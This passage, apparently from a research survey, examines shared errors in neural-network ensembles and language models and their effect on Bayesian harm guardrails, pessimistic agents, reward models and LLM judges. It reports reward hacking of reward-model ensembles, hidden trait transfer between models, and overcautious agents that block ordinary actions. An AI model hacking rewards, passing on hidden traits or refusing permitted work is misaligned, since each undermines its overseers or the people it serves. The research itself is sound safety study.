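By the same calculation, disagreement among members is a good measure of uncertainty in this ideal case, because their spread estimates $v$, which is also the average squared error of the posterior mean. Under a misspecified prior, $v$ and that error can differ by any amount. In the two-weight model with true weights $(10, -8)$, the posterior prediction at $(1,-1)$ has mean 0 and variance 2, but the correct answer is 18. Averaging ten members instead of using one reduces the expected squared error from 326 to 324.2,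 and the problem can't be detected from their spread.

Estimating $\rho$ therefore requires inputs with known answers. Researchers can measure the correlation between real networks' errors on a labelled test set, but the value may not hold after a distribution shift.

### Giving weight to a cautious minority

If the true hypothesis may be in the minority, a system could let a minority of hypotheses block an action instead of averaging the predictions of all hypotheses. In February 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed such an AI in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. It would track all the plausible hypotheses about the world and reject an action if any of them predicted major harm. If the true hypothesis is among them and predicts such harm, the rule blocks the action, however many others predict safety.

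Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, illustrate the idea with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory that fits the available data, and one theory is correct, but nobody knows which. A vote can go wrong if the correct member is outnumbered, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct member's.

The rule needs a definition of "plausible" that keeps the true hypothesis in the set. Bengio and his co-authors use the fact that data generated by the true hypothesis rarely reduce its posterior probability by a large factor. If $q_t$ is that probability after $t$ observations, the expected value of $1/q_t$ never rises from one observation to the next. A positive quantity with this property has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. So, with probability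 at least $1-\delta$, $q_t$ never falls below $\delta$ times the true hypothesis's prior probability. The observations don't have to be independent, so the result still holds when the system's actions affect what it observes.

The hypotheses are ranked from most to least probable, and the plausible set contains each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the total probability of itself and everything ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true hypothesis is always in the set. As long as it is, the highest harm probability that any hypothesis in the set assigns to an action is an upper bound on that action's true harm probability.

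This guarantee can require considering very improbable hypotheses. Their experiment used 1,024 equally probable hypotheses, so a 95% guarantee needs $\alpha$ below $0.05/1024$, or about 0.00005. An ensemble of ten posterior samples has a 99.95% chance of missing a hypothesis with that probability. It would need about 61,000 samples to have a 95% chance of including it.

In the experiment, an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions whose rewards depended on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones. Each episode lasted up to 25 steps, but a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that killed the agent and ended the episode, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. Over 10,000 episodes, Bengio and colleagues compared several guardrails, which block actions whose estimated harm is too high. The cautious guardrail blocked almost every action when $\alpha$ was close to 0, so the agent seldom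 died but earned little. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent died often. At intermediate values, it performed slightly better or slightly worse than a guardrail that used the ordinary posterior average.

The experiment favoured Bayesian methods because the hidden list was drawn from the same uniform distribution that served as the prior. The theorem also requires the truth to have some prior probability, a condition Bengio summarises as "a sufficiently broad prior" in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*.

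An example in the paper's appendix shows what can happen when the prior excludes the true hypothesis. A fair coin is tossed repeatedly, but the prior allows only two hypotheses, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. If the biases are 90% and the hypotheses start with even odds, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the heads hypothesis by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. After 55 heads and 45 tails, an ordinary result for a fair coin, those odds are $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion to one. Ten posterior samples would all give tails a probability of 10% instead of the true 50%, and so would the most cautious hypothesis in almost any plausible set. If the next tosses brought ten more tails than heads, the odds would be even again.

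### Pessimistic agents and mentors

Michael Cohen, a co-author of the harm-bound paper, had earlier used sets of hypotheses to make an agent cautious. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that keeps a set of world models with high posterior probability. The agent chooses the policy with the best expected reward under the worst model in the set, and a pessimism parameter determines the set's size.

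"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that, given suitable assumptions about the class of models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. The designers don't have to know in advance which events would be bad. The proof uses a model that matches the true world until the event occurs and gives the lowest possible reward ever after. Until the event happens, this model and the true one fit the data equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. If the pessimistic model started out a thousandth as probable as the true one, it stays a thousandth as probable. A large enough set of the most probable models therefore always includes it, and the agent avoids the event because it plans for the worst case in that set.

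An agent like this might never do anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent sometimes lets the mentor act and learns from the result, which can disprove overly pessimistic models. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. The 2024 harm bound adapts a later theorem by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda on agents that learn by imitation. Bengio and his co-authors list overcaution as an open problem and suggest a mentor as a possible remedy.

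### Whether an ordinary ensemble would do as well

Bengio's first proposal was disputed in *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, a thread on LessWrong, a forum where researchers debate AI safety. The main critic, whom another commenter calls Ryan, argued that explicit Bayesian inference would hardly improve on an ordinary ensemble, because he regards an ensemble as already a small set of posterior samples. He argued from Hoeffding's inequality that if all $N$ members give harm a tiny probability, the exact posterior probability of harm would probably be at most about $1/N$. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound than that, but the calculation for unanimous samples comes close, with a bound of $3/N$ at 95% confidence.

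Ryan's premise is less certain than his arithmetic. He expects networks trained from different random starts to approximate posterior samples very well, and calls this a prediction of singular learning theory. But that theory describes how much posterior probability a region has, not how often training reaches it. In the digit experiments by Mingard and colleagues, a function's posterior probability and how often training found it could differ by a factor of several, even for common functions. Such a difference hardly matters for a hypothesis with half of the posterior probability, but it could determine whether an ensemble includes a hypothesis with only a few percent.

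Ryan also doubts that hypotheses with very low probability are useful for caution. For example, he expects a fair amount of posterior probability on the hypothesis that harm occurs whenever a human wouldn't understand what is going on, so a system that responded to every improbable warning would be paralysed. Suppose this hypothesis has 1% of the posterior and the correct warning about a particular action has 0.1%. Any threshold low enough to include the correct warning also includes the false alarm, so the system blocks every action that humans don't understand. Better inference can't separate the two without a different prior or evidence about such actions. Cohen and Hutter's mentor provides that evidence.

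One commenter replied that an exact posterior would let the designer choose how probable a warning must be before the system responds, and vary that threshold with the context. Ryan answered that designers can already do this with the output of an ordinary classifier or ensemble. Another commenter thought that an indecisive AI could still do useful work, such as inventing technology, but worried that its programmers would keep making it less cautious until it became useful.

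The debate continued in the comments on a post about *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues. The paper proposes checking an AI's outputs against a mathematical model of the world and a formal definition of acceptable effects. Skalse defended the Bayesian part of Bengio's plan. He argued that ordinary networks give too much weight to one pattern and too little to others that fit the training data equally well. His example was a network that was meant to distinguish types of tank but learned to distinguish night from day, and he suggested that adversarial examples may have a similar explanation. A learner that kept track of all the plausible patterns would detect that they give conflicting predictions for a new image.

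Ryan replied that this depends on the prior. With the prior that the network architecture induces, the posterior will contain many networks with the same spurious correlation as a trained network or an ensemble. The shared-error formula supports his point, because drawing more samples from the same posterior reduces $v/N$ without changing $b$. In the tank example, suppose functions that use the tank's shape have 2% of the posterior probability and functions that use brightness have the rest. Ten samples would have only an 18% chance of including at least one function that uses shape, and even the exact posterior average would give brightness 98% of the weight.

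Skalse agreed that a Bayesian learner with the neural-network prior should, in the limit, behave very much like a large ensemble. He listed four advantages that explicit inference might still have:

- It might approximate the posterior with far less computation than a very large ensemble.
- Theoretical guarantees might be easier to prove for it.
- It might make it easier to condition on events that are very improbable under the posterior, such as the execution of a particular complex plan.
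- Its prior might be easier to interpret or change.

He described these as possibilities that nobody can assess without a concrete algorithm. Ryan considered the first three unimportant. He agreed that an interpretable model would be valuable, but thought an ensemble of interpretable models would provide most of the benefit without Bayesian inference.

The first and third advantages seem more important than Ryan allows if the system is meant to respond to rare hypotheses, since the 95% guarantee in Bengio's small experiment would already require tens of thousands of samples. They matter much less if the system acts on an average. In response to the worry about paralysis, Skalse argued that a system doesn't need to be confident in any complete hypothesis. A particular floor plan for a randomly chosen building may have a probability below one in a million, but the building almost certainly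 has a door. This argument works when nearly all the hypotheses agree on the relevant fact, but not when a persistent minority predicts harm.

Ryan also asked why, if a different prior is better, one couldn't approximate it by adding a penalty to ordinary training. A penalty can partly do this, but even one that expresses the right prior can remove the disagreement among members, as weight decay did in the two-weight model. Random anchors restore some of that disagreement for Gaussian priors over weights. It's much less clear what penalty on the weights would express a prior over computer programs or scientific theories.

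The thread contained little experimental evidence. One commenter recalled that Adam Gleave had tried Bayesian logistic regression on the internal features of a large language model at DeepMind in 2021, and that it had not improved on ensembling for the tasks he considered. This is a second-hand memory of one unpublished test, which used the simplest method. That method leaves the language model's features fixed, so it can't correct an error in them.

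The two sides also disagreed about how hard it is to find out what a hypothesis implies about harm. Ryan considers this a general form of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and thinks it accounts for nearly all the difficulty of the proposal. One defender in the first thread replied that the Bayesian approach might avoid the problem by learning many plausible ways of evaluating harm and acting cautiously with respect to all of them. Skalse thought that detecting whether an action would be harmful might not be very hard, given a world model and a formal definition of harm. A forum post introducing the harm-bound paper, also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, is closer to Ryan's view and says that the harm estimates would probably require a solution to ELK.

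In the paper's example of this difficulty, one hypothesis predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when people record harm. As long as the records are accurate, both fit equally well, and their relative probability stays the same as in the prior. If the records fail even once, the data start to favour the wrong hypothesis. A sufficiently cautious system would keep both in its plausible set until then. If tampering with the records also counts as harm under the true hypothesis, such a system could try to avoid the first instance of tampering. A system that averages over the hypotheses might not, if the prior gave much more weight to the hypothesis about records.

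### A posterior over explanations instead of networks

More recently, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) replaced the neural-network prior with a prior over causal models written as programs, which favours short programs. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, they propose a system called the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement in natural language is true. Its target is the posterior over these causal models. They assume that at least one of the models is correct, and argue that programs of unlimited length could express every known scientific model.

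The Predictor is still a neural network. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that ordinary stochastic gradient descent could train it on an objective whose global minimum is the Bayesian predictor. This is close to Ryan's suggestion of building a better prior into ordinary training. A network that reaches the minimum gives the new posterior's answers, whatever functions its architecture is biased toward. If training falls short, that bias can still affect the answers. The paper acknowledges that the network's fast, direct answers may be incoherent and brittle on unfamiliar inputs, and adds a slower procedure that generates explanatory statements and averages over them.

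The proposal also changes the training data, which could remove one source of shared error. If many documents repeat a falsehood, networks trained to continue those documents will all learn to repeat it. The new dataset would record that a particular source made the claim, and treat the truth of the claim as a separate unknown. The posterior could then account for the repetition without giving the claim a high probability. Bengio and colleagues assume that this distinction generalises to subjects with few directly verified facts, and they say the assumption needs testing.

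The new guardrail compares the estimated odds of harm from an answer with the odds if the system gives no answer, and withholds the answer if the difference is too large. This partly addresses an objection from the first LessWrong thread, that doing nothing can also cause harm. The guardrail uses the Predictor's estimate of the posterior probability, not the most cautious plausible hypothesis. In the earlier example, where the true hypothesis has 0.1% of the posterior and assigns harm a probability of 100%, an accurate estimate would be 0.1%. A guardrail with a threshold below 0.1% would stop the action, whereas ten posterior samples would usually give no warning.

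The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor which systematically underestimates harm in a coordinated way. It considers all Predictors with about the same training loss and bounds the probability of ending with a dangerous one by

$$C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of Predictors at any one level of loss that are dangerous, under the random distribution from which training starts. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction. In the earlier one-weight example, family B held 10% of the weights that fit the data but received half of the training runs, so training increased its share by a factor of five. Bengio and his co-authors argue that the factor should be small for their system because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers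 in the world. If dangerous Predictors are rare enough at the start, they would remain rare even if training increased their fraction by a factor of a thousand.

The theorem measures harm under the posterior, not under the true distribution of events. Bengio and colleagues state that it does not settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards, and that it does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. If an action carried a real hazard with a posterior probability of one in a million, and the guardrail's threshold were one in a thousand, the guardrail would allow the action even with a perfectly trained Predictor.

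## Why separately trained networks make the same errors

An ensemble corrects a member's error only if enough of the other members get the same input right. Besides training data, members may share an architecture, a training method, a preference for certain patterns, or a pretrained network they all started from. Experiments that vary these one or two at a time give a rough idea of how much each adds to the shared error.

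### Measuring shared errors

Two accurate models give the same answer on most inputs even if their errors are unrelated, so raw agreement is a poor measure. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two raters. They score each answer only as right or wrong. If two models have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and err independently, the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong will be

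$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

If the observed share is $c_{\text{obs}}$, kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A kappa of 0 means that the models' errors overlap no more than chance implies, and a kappa of 1 means that the models err on exactly the same inputs. Two models with 90% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of inputs by chance. If the observed figure is 94%, kappa is $0.12/0.18$, or 0.67. Both models are then wrong on 7% of inputs, compared with 1% by chance.

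Kappa also indicates how much an ensemble can gain. Let $e(x)$ be the probability that a newly trained member gets input $x$ wrong, and $\bar e$ its average over inputs. For two members trained independently by the same recipe,

$$\kappa = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[e(x)]}{\bar e\,(1-\bar e)}.$$

If members were exact posterior samples, $e(x)$ would be the posterior probability of the hypotheses that get $x$ wrong. A kappa of 0.67 at 90% accuracy could arise if every member got the same 6.9% of inputs wrong and each also got a random 3.3% of the rest wrong. A majority vote among many members would correct almost all the random errors but would still get the 6.9% wrong.

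Kappa does not depend on which wrong answer a model gives. If one network calls a heron a stork and another calls it a crane, the two count as making the same error, although averaging their predictions might help.

Geirhos and his co-authors compared sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The test pictures were outlines, silhouettes, and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. In all three tests, the networks' errors overlapped with one another more than people's errors did. The highest kappa, 0.793, was between a network with 121 layers and one with 18 layers and a different pattern of connections. That figure probably overstates the typical overlap, because it is the highest value among 120 pairs and was measured on only 160 outline drawings.

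In the test on 1,280 images with conflicting shapes and textures, kappa was 0.711 between ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the primate visual system. It was 0.331 between people, and less than 0.07 between people and either network. This suggests that the networks' shared errors don't come only from images that are hard for everyone, because people should then have failed on the same ones.

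### Changing the seed, the architecture and the data

Changing only the seed produces different functions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained convolutional networks from different random starts on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The networks' predictions differed from each other much more than those of successive snapshots from a single training run. Their final weight vectors were also almost perpendicular, though that alone proves little, since very different weights can compute the same function.

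They were still more alike than independent errors would make them. For two networks with accuracy $a$ on a task with $C$ classes, Fort and his co-authors calculate that networks with unrelated errors would disagree on a share

$$2a(1-a) + (1-a)^2\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

of inputs. At 90% accuracy on ten classes, this is 18.9%. The trained networks did not reach the corresponding limit.

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, also varied the rest of the training method. They paired a ResNet-50 with other models that had similar accuracy on ImageNet, between 74% and 78%, and counted the images that only one model of each pair classified correctly. Kappa follows from these counts and the models' accuracies:

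| Second model | Main difference from the ResNet-50 | Only one correct | $\kappa$ | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Seed | 8.5% | 0.76 | 77.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 11.4% | 0.68 | 78.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture (a transformer) | 14.7% | 0.60 | 78.9% |
| SimCLR | Training objective | 12.8% | 0.65 | 78.4% |
| CLIP-S | Objective and data | 16.9% | 0.54 | 80.4% |
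| ALIGN, zero-shot | Objective and data, no ImageNet labels | 23.0% | 0.37 | 83.4% |

SimCLR first learns to recognise altered copies of the same image, without labels. CLIP and ALIGN learn to match images from the web with their captions. "Zero-shot" means the model classifies ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet labels.

Adding a second ResNet-50 to the first raised accuracy by about one percentage point, while adding ALIGN raised it by seven. How much the added model differed from the first mattered more than how accurate it was. A zero-shot version of CLIP-S was 63% accurate, but adding it to a ResNet-50 raised accuracy to about 78%, slightly more than adding a second ResNet-50 did.

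We can't fully separate the causes from the table, because CLIP-S and ALIGN differ from the ResNet-50 in architecture, objective and data. Two other results suggest that the source of the data matters more than its amount. A small vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet comes, had a kappa of 0.65 with the ResNet-50, no lower than the 0.60 of the transformer trained on ImageNet alone. And when Gontijo-Lopes and his co-authors fitted a final layer of ALIGN to ImageNet labels, its kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.47, even though its higher accuracy limited how far its errors could overlap with those of the ResNet-50.

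Even the ResNet-50 and zero-shot ALIGN both misclassified about 12.5% of images, roughly twice the share expected by chance. Some of these images may have wrong or ambiguous labels, in which case no change in training would remove the apparent error.

### The simplest feature wins

Networks trained on the same data may also make the same errors because training leads them all to the same pattern when several patterns predict the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tests this with datasets built so that every predictive pattern is known. In one dataset, each example is a list of 50 numbers. The first number is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. Each of the other 49 also determines the label perfectly, but its values fall into five bands that alternate between the classes,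 so separating the classes with it takes four thresholds.

Shah and colleagues shuffled numbers among the examples to find out which ones a trained network used. Shuffling the single-threshold number reduced the network to guessing, but shuffling all the banded numbers made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. The networks reached 100% accuracy when the single-threshold number was absent from the data, so they were able to learn the bands.

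The same happened with images that showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard architectures relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it could use only the vehicles.

A simpler version of the data, for which Shah and colleagues prove a theorem, helps explain why a new seed changes so little. The label $y$ is −1 or 1, and the first input $x_1$ equals $y$. The second input $x_2$ is 0 for one class and −1 or 1, equally often, for the other. Early in training, gradient descent changes a hidden unit's weight on input $i$ roughly in proportion to the average of $y x_i$ over the examples that activate the unit.

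1. The average of $y x_1$ is 1, so the weights on $x_1$ grow quickly. The average of $y x_2$ is close to 0, because the −1s cancel the 1s, so the weights on $x_2$ hardly move.
2. Once the outputs based on $x_1$ are correct by the margin that the loss requires, the loss is zero and its gradient vanishes.
3. The weights on $x_2$ remain near their small random starting values, too small to affect the classification.
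4. Another seed changes those starting values but not the averages, which depend on the data. The next member therefore learns $x_1$ as well.

Functions that use $x_2$ instead of $x_1$ fit the training data just as well, but no ensemble member learns one. If the two inputs conflict after a distribution shift, all members base their predictions on $x_1$, and their agreement does not show that the training data also supported the opposite answer.

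Shah and colleagues then tested ensembles. They made the single-threshold number uninformative for half of the examples, so that a classifier relying on it could be right only 75% of the time. The other 49 numbers still determined every label. Single networks were 75% accurate, and so were ensembles of three, five and ten, because the members misclassified the same examples.

The result was different when all 50 numbers had five bands. Single networks were again about 75% accurate, now because the training set was small, but networks trained from different seeds relied on different numbers. Ensembles of five and ten improved accuracy by about 15% and 20%. Random starts can therefore lead an ensemble's members to use different features when those features are equally simple, but in these experiments they didn't lead any member to use a more complex feature over a simpler one.

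Whether posterior samples would do better depends on the prior. When both features predict perfectly, the posterior may also favour the simple one, since simple functions occupy more of weight space. This is less clear when the simple feature is unreliable. In another experiment, the simple feature was 95% accurate on 40,000 training examples, so a network that relied on it had to memorise about 2,000 exceptions to fit the data. A function with that many exceptions needs a much longer description than one that uses a few bands, so by the earlier description-length argument it should have a much lower prior probability.

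Yet the networks relied on the unreliable number and reached only about 95% test accuracy, even with the best of 180 combinations of training settings. This suggests that training missed functions with more posterior probability than those it found, though Shah and colleagues did not estimate the posterior. If this inference is right, better sampling would remove this shared error.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers had demonstrated the bias on semi-synthetic datasets like these because features are easier to define there. They define the bias rigorously and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. The effect seems less extreme on natural photographs. Two ResNet-50s with different seeds had a kappa of 0.76, so they can't have relied on exactly the same features in the same way.

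### Shared pretraining

Most language models go through two stages of training. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a general network, and fine-tuning on a smaller dataset adapts it to a task. An ensemble of fine-tuned networks often starts from one pretrained network, because pretraining costs much more than fine-tuning.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much this reduces diversity. They studied reward models, networks that score another model's outputs and usually learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. A language model trained to earn high scores may learn to exploit errors in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking.

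Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their seed, which set the starting weights and determined which part of the corpus each network was trained on. They then fine-tuned each network five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each size and task. All 25 had similar accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. For the largest models on a summarisation task, mean accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

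Two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 new outputs more than half the time, in both summarisation and dialogue. Reward models also gave high scores to answers chosen by a model from their own pretraining run, while models from other runs scored the same answers much lower. Since all the reward models used the same preference data, much of the overlap between models from the same run must come from pretraining.

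Eisenstein and colleagues compared two ensembles of five. The members of one had different pretraining seeds, and the members of the other had the same pretrained network and different fine-tuning seeds. Each ensemble selected the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model judged whether the selected summary was better than an ordinary one from the same language model:

| Reward model | Selected summary judged better |
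|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining runs | 90% |

The judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. A separate language model not trained on those data also rated the ensembles above single models. By its ratings, separate pretraining again had an advantage on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly in selecting dialogue answers. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, ensembles helped little and separate pretraining hardly mattered.

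Some errors persisted when every member had its own pretraining run. After reinforcement learning against such an ensemble, about half of a dialogue model's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and contained longer passages copied from the source. In the factual-accuracy task, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, the members generally rewarded the same pattern.

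People had slightly preferred longer summaries in the training data, and every reward model extended that preference to lengths the data did not cover. Training the language model then pushed its outputs towards those lengths. This kind of selection pressure makes shared errors worse, just as an agent that searches through many actions will find the few that an ensemble wrongly approves.

Using the lowest score in the ensemble was worse overall than the other ways of combining scores. This method is a simple form of the cautious rule that lets a minority block an action.

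Later work has often reduced the compute that reward-model ensembles need by having their members share more weights. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes one method that attaches several output layers to a single network, and another that gives each member a small set of additional weights. Both avoid repeated pretraining, but they also lose the variation between members that helped most in the experiments on summaries.

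### Shared starting weights

Ensemble members that start from a common pretrained network share its weights as well as its learned features. Fort and his co-authors separated two sources of randomness in small networks, the starting weights and the order of the training data. Both added diversity, but the starting weights added more. The order of the data mattered more at high learning rates, where each batch moves the weights further.

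When training runs separate also matters. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) cites a 2020 result by Frankle and colleagues, who trained copies of a network together and then continued with different data orders. If the copies separated after a certain point early in training, the loss stayed low along a straight line between their final weights. Networks with different random starts reliably end in separate low-loss regions. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network separate only after pretraining, so they probably resemble the copies that separated after that early point.

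Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect of shared starting weights in 2025. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they prompted a "teacher" language model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes acquired the teacher's preference, although the training data never mentioned cats.

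A short calculation shows how shared starting weights could allow this. Suppose that the student has weights $w_0$ and the teacher has weights $w_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is small and includes whatever produces the preference. On an input $x$, the teacher's output differs from the student's by approximately $\nabla_w f_{w_0}(x) \cdot \delta$. If the student learns to match the teacher's outputs under squared error, one gradient step changes its weights by

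$$\Delta w = \eta \sum_i \big(\nabla_w f_{w_0}(x_i) \cdot \delta\big)\, \nabla_w f_{w_0}(x_i),$$

and therefore

$$\Delta w \cdot \delta = \eta \sum_i \big(\nabla_w f_{w_0}(x_i) \cdot \delta\big)^2 \;\ge\; 0.$$

The student's step can't point away from the teacher's weights, whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher had started from different weights than the student, the difference between their outputs would no longer have this form, and the student's step would not tend to reproduce the teacher's other traits.

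The calculation covers only small changes and does not predict how strong the effect will be. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a smaller open model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes its models, so the cause is harder to establish in those models.

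Members of an ordinary deep ensemble learn from the same labels, not from each other's outputs, so they wouldn't acquire errors in this way. The effect could matter for an ensemble of related language models if some learn from text that others generated.

### Larger members

Larger networks are usually more accurate, but disagreement among them may be a worse guide to their remaining errors. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) found that epistemic uncertainty, measured by disagreement, collapsed as models grew, both in simple networks and in larger image classifiers, including ResNets and vision transformers.

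Kirsch suggests that a large network may behave like an ensemble of smaller ones inside it. Suppose each small network has a shared squared error $b^2 = 0.6$ and an individual variance $v = 0.4$. A large network that averages four of them has the same shared error, but its individual variance is $0.4/4 = 0.1$. Averaging the predictions of five small networks gives an expected squared error of $0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68$, and averaging those of five large ones gives $0.6 + 0.1/5 = 0.62$. Replacing the small networks with large ones therefore reduces the ensemble's error by about 9% and the variance among its members by 75%, while the correlation between two members' errors rises from 0.6 to 0.86.

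To test the idea, Kirsch built ensembles of ensembles, and disagreement among their members collapsed in the same way. He also divided large models into diverse sub-models and recovered much of the lost uncertainty. Both results support his explanation, though he presents it only as a possible one.

Ensemble members can still disagree when the networks are very large. In the earlier formula for infinitely wide networks, members can differ because part of each one's random starting function survives training. In the experiments on reward models, even at 3 billion parameters, models from different pretraining runs scored each other's chosen answers much lower than models from the same run did.

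## Shared errors across language models

The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random choices, so it makes sense to ask whether they are distributed like samples from one posterior. Language models from different developers have no such common distribution, since nobody has defined a prior from which GPT, Claude and Gemini would all be draws, and each developer chooses its own data, network size and training method. But these choices overlap. Most large language models are transformers trained to predict text, much of it from the same public web pages, and developers fine-tune them in similar ways. Researchers can't derive from theory how far the models' errors should coincide, so they have to measure it.

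### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Kappa treats two models as making the same error even if they choose different wrong options. The difference matters in a vote, because a minority of correct answers can win if the wrong answers are scattered. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. The answers came from two public leaderboards of exam-style questions, one run by the company HuggingFace and the other, Helm, by Stanford University.

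| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | Mostly 10 | 4 |
| Agreement if wrong choices were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Pairs above the random level | 100% | 97.5% |

Some pairs of models almost always gave the same answer when both were wrong. A Llama model that reads images and a related text-only Llama did so 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

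In a regression over all pairs of models, two models of average accuracy from different companies have a fitted agreement of 60% on Helm. A shared company adds 2 percentage points, and agreement rises by 14 points if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HuggingFace, the baseline is 40%. The same increase in accuracy adds only 5 points, while a shared company adds 7 and a shared base architecture adds 8. Many HuggingFace entries are fine-tuned versions of other people's models, so a shared architecture there probably often means shared pretrained weights.

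More accurate models may agree more often when they are wrong because of which questions they still miss, rather than because the models are more alike. Suppose half of a test's questions have three equally plausible wrong options, so two models that are both wrong agree a third of the time. The other half have one tempting wrong option, and two models that are both wrong agree 80% of the time. Weak models that miss both kinds equally often will agree on 57% of the questions they both miss. Strong models that miss only the tempting kind will agree on 80%, even though the agreement rate for each kind of question is the same. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for such differences between questions and between wrong answers.

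### Models that judge other models

Developers often use one language model to grade another, and shared errors distort the grades. Suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60% correctly, all of which the judge also gets right. Both models get 20% of the questions wrong, and they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those. If the judge accepts answers that match its own, it will mark 60% + 12% = 72% of the weaker model's answers as correct. When Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, it overrated models less accurate than itself, and often overrated models from its own company most. It underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

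Goel and colleagues studied the same problem in a 2025 paper, *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*. According to Kim and colleagues, the paper's similarity measure corrects for accuracy, as kappa does, but counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities that each model gives to all the options, so it can capture how similar two predictions are even when the top choices differ. For example, one model might give two options 51% and 49% while another gives them 49% and 51%. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models similar to themselves, and that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

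Shared errors also matter when many organisations use different models for the same decision. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked the applicants independently at random, 0.3% would get no interview. With a randomly chosen language model at each firm, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates for every job, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference.

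### Estimates of quantities

Numerical answers allow a finer test because errors in opposite directions can cancel. A Fermi problem asks for a quantity that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the participants at a conference drink. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers to 529 such problems from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate a hundred times too high has an error of 2.

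Each model answered each problem about 350 times. After Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the model's mean error on each problem in each run, the correlation between two answers' remaining deviations was between −0.010 and 0.032, depending on the model. This is expected, because repeated answers are independent draws from the model's output distribution. Unlike with a deep ensemble, the sampling is known to be correct.

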